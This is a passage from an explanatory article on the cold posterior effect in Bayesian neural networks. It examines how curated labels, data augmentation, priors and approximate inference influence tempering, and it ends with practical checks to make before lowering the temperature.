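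The test with 50 labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the extra labels also make the likelihood about 50 times stronger. Noci, Roth and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), found that giving the likelihood extra weight had the same effect, even with a weight far below the number of annotators. They conclude that curation can't explain the whole effect. The galaxy comparison is more convincing, because the two sets were the same size and had the same number of labels per image.

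### Augmented images

Most image networks train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. Training usually averages the log-loss over the copies, so each picture counts as one observation no matter how many copies the network sees. If the copies carry some independent information, this undercounts the data.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran the CIFAR-10 experiment using the 2020 code, with and without data augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately and so keeps the examples independent in the likelihood.

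| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation they used. They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a far more accurate method, to sample the posterior without augmentation on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, the computation equalled more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were more accurate than those of ordinary training and of ensembles of separately trained networks. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of all the temperatures they tried. Kapoor and colleagues likewise report that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the benefit of cooling,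 including in the 2020 examples.

Practitioners rarely want to remove augmentation, since the highest accuracy in the table comes from augmentation and cooling together. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), treat the copies of an image as correlated observations and prove that tempering then approximates the correct posterior. The right exponent can exceed 1 without reaching the number of copies. For example, if the errors of ten copies had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the copies would be equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent observations. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to one, like the clerk's duplicates.

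It is unclear how much of the cold posterior effect comes from an invalid likelihood. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models that include augmentation in a proper likelihood, and cooling still helped. However, a proper likelihood can still undercount the information in the images. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* links the strength of the effect to how much information the augmented images add about the process that generated the data.

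### Priors

A Gaussian prior on each weight can imply implausible beliefs about the whole network. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from their prior, each draw assigned most of the training images to just a few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

Later evidence on priors varies with the problem and the method of inference. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found accuracies of 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that heavy-tailed priors could weaken the cold posterior effect when they sampled with noisy gradients.

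The clearest recent case for a better prior comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. In Q-learning, a network predicts the total future reward of each action and learns from the gap between that prediction and a later one. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) ran a Bayesian version on four simplified video games at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even though they had tuned the other settings at T = 1. Neither human annotation nor data augmentation can explain this result, because the data involved neither.

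The weights of trained Q-networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution. Switching to a Laplace prior improved the scores at T = 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks improved them further and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the games. Neither change made much difference at T = 0.

A statistical test also rejected the Gaussian error model in every environment. With an error distribution learned from a trained agent instead, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, but in the fourth the agent learned nothing. Scores were also well below those with the Gaussian error model and the learned prior. The learned distribution had a sharp peak, which probably made it hard to optimise. Eliminating the cold posterior effect is therefore not evidence that a model has improved.

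### Samplers and approximations

Even with the right model and prior, computing the posterior inaccurately can make a colder one predict better. Gradient noise from small batches raises the effective temperature, which a lower T can offset. In their film-review experiment, which used no data augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues got much better results at T = 1 with larger batches, though T below 1 remained best.

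Variational approximations that treat every weight as independent produce the effect in a different way. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the predictive variance of these approximations, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. The excess variance grows with the number of coefficients. Suppose every training input is a multiple of the vector (1, …, 1), the prior variance is 1, and the data add a precision of 100 along that direction. The table gives the variance of a prediction for an input of length 1.

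| Coefficients | Exact variance | Approximate variance | T that corrects it | T that corrects inputs at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.909 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 coefficients, the approximation spreads the information so thinly that its predictions are almost as uncertain as the prior's. A temperature near 0.01 corrects this for inputs like the training data. For inputs at right angles to the training data, the approximation is too confident and needs a temperature above 1.

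*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven methods of inference and four families of priors on three image benchmarks, without data augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice among Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t priors made little difference. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for variational methods and weak for most methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. It was mixed for the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the MAP estimate. The variational methods were also the least accurate at their best temperatures, so cooling did not make up for their poor approximation of the posterior.

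The study kept each prior's scale fixed and had a small tuning budget, so it doesn't show that priors are unimportant in general. Its benchmarks are also curated, which may contribute to the gains from cooling. But all the methods used the same prior family, augmentation and labels, so the differences between them must come from the inference and its tuning.

### Sharper for networks, flatter for ridge

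In the ridge experiment with easy points, the likelihood overcounted the evidence, so the remedy was η below 1. A label that several annotators agreed on, or an image seen in many versions, carries more information than the likelihood assumes, which calls for a sharper posterior, with η above 1. This can also happen in regression. In the example with the noise concentrated near x = 0, the slope's interval would have had the right width at η = 7, which is outside the SafeBayes grid.

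The smaller η in the ridge experiment also strengthened the penalty, whereas cooling a whole posterior only reduces the variation between sampled networks. That variation is much larger in networks than in small regressions. In a linear model with a flat prior, a posterior draw's total training log-loss exceeds the best fit's by an average of T/2 per coefficient. With 50 coefficients, this excess is negligible when spread over 10,000 observations, but a network can have more weights than observations. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. The theorems showing that predictions are insensitive to η in large samples assume a concentrated posterior, so they do not apply here.

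### Before changing the temperature

The easiest check is to count how many times the program includes each example in the likelihood. A program that averages the log-loss over n examples and forgets to multiply by n has set η = 1/n, and a "cold" posterior may undo that mistake. Programs can also make the opposite error and give the data too much weight. Wenzel and colleagues traced one published temperature of 1/√n to an implementation mistake and another, of 1/5, to counting the data five times.

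Next, the analyst can test the inference on artificial data. This involves drawing weights from the prior, generating labels from that network, running the usual method at several temperatures, and repeating the process for many draws. The model and prior are correct by construction, so T = 1 should predict best on average. If a lower temperature predicts better on average, the approximation is at fault, and a larger batch, a smaller step or a different method is a better remedy than lowering the temperature.

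If the inference passes its checks, one can rerun the real problem without augmentation and with a normalisation layer that treats examples separately. A large change in the best temperature would suggest a problem with the likelihood. When several labels per example exist, it makes sense to use all of them at T = 1 before considering a power. It also helps to draw networks from the prior and look at their predictions, as Wenzel and colleagues did.

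Any temperature that still seems necessary should be chosen using validation data that resemble the data the network will be used on. Odgers and colleagues found that their approximation often needed T above 1 on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found the opposite with accurate sampling. On handwritten digits with added noise, their T = 1 networks lost accuracy much faster than ordinarily trained networks, and lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap.

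Cheng and colleagues advise first choosing an inference method (starting with ensembles), then tuning the temperature, and finally comparing simple priors. Aitchison warns that a need for very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the inference or the prior. Anyone who reports intervals still has to check their coverage separately.
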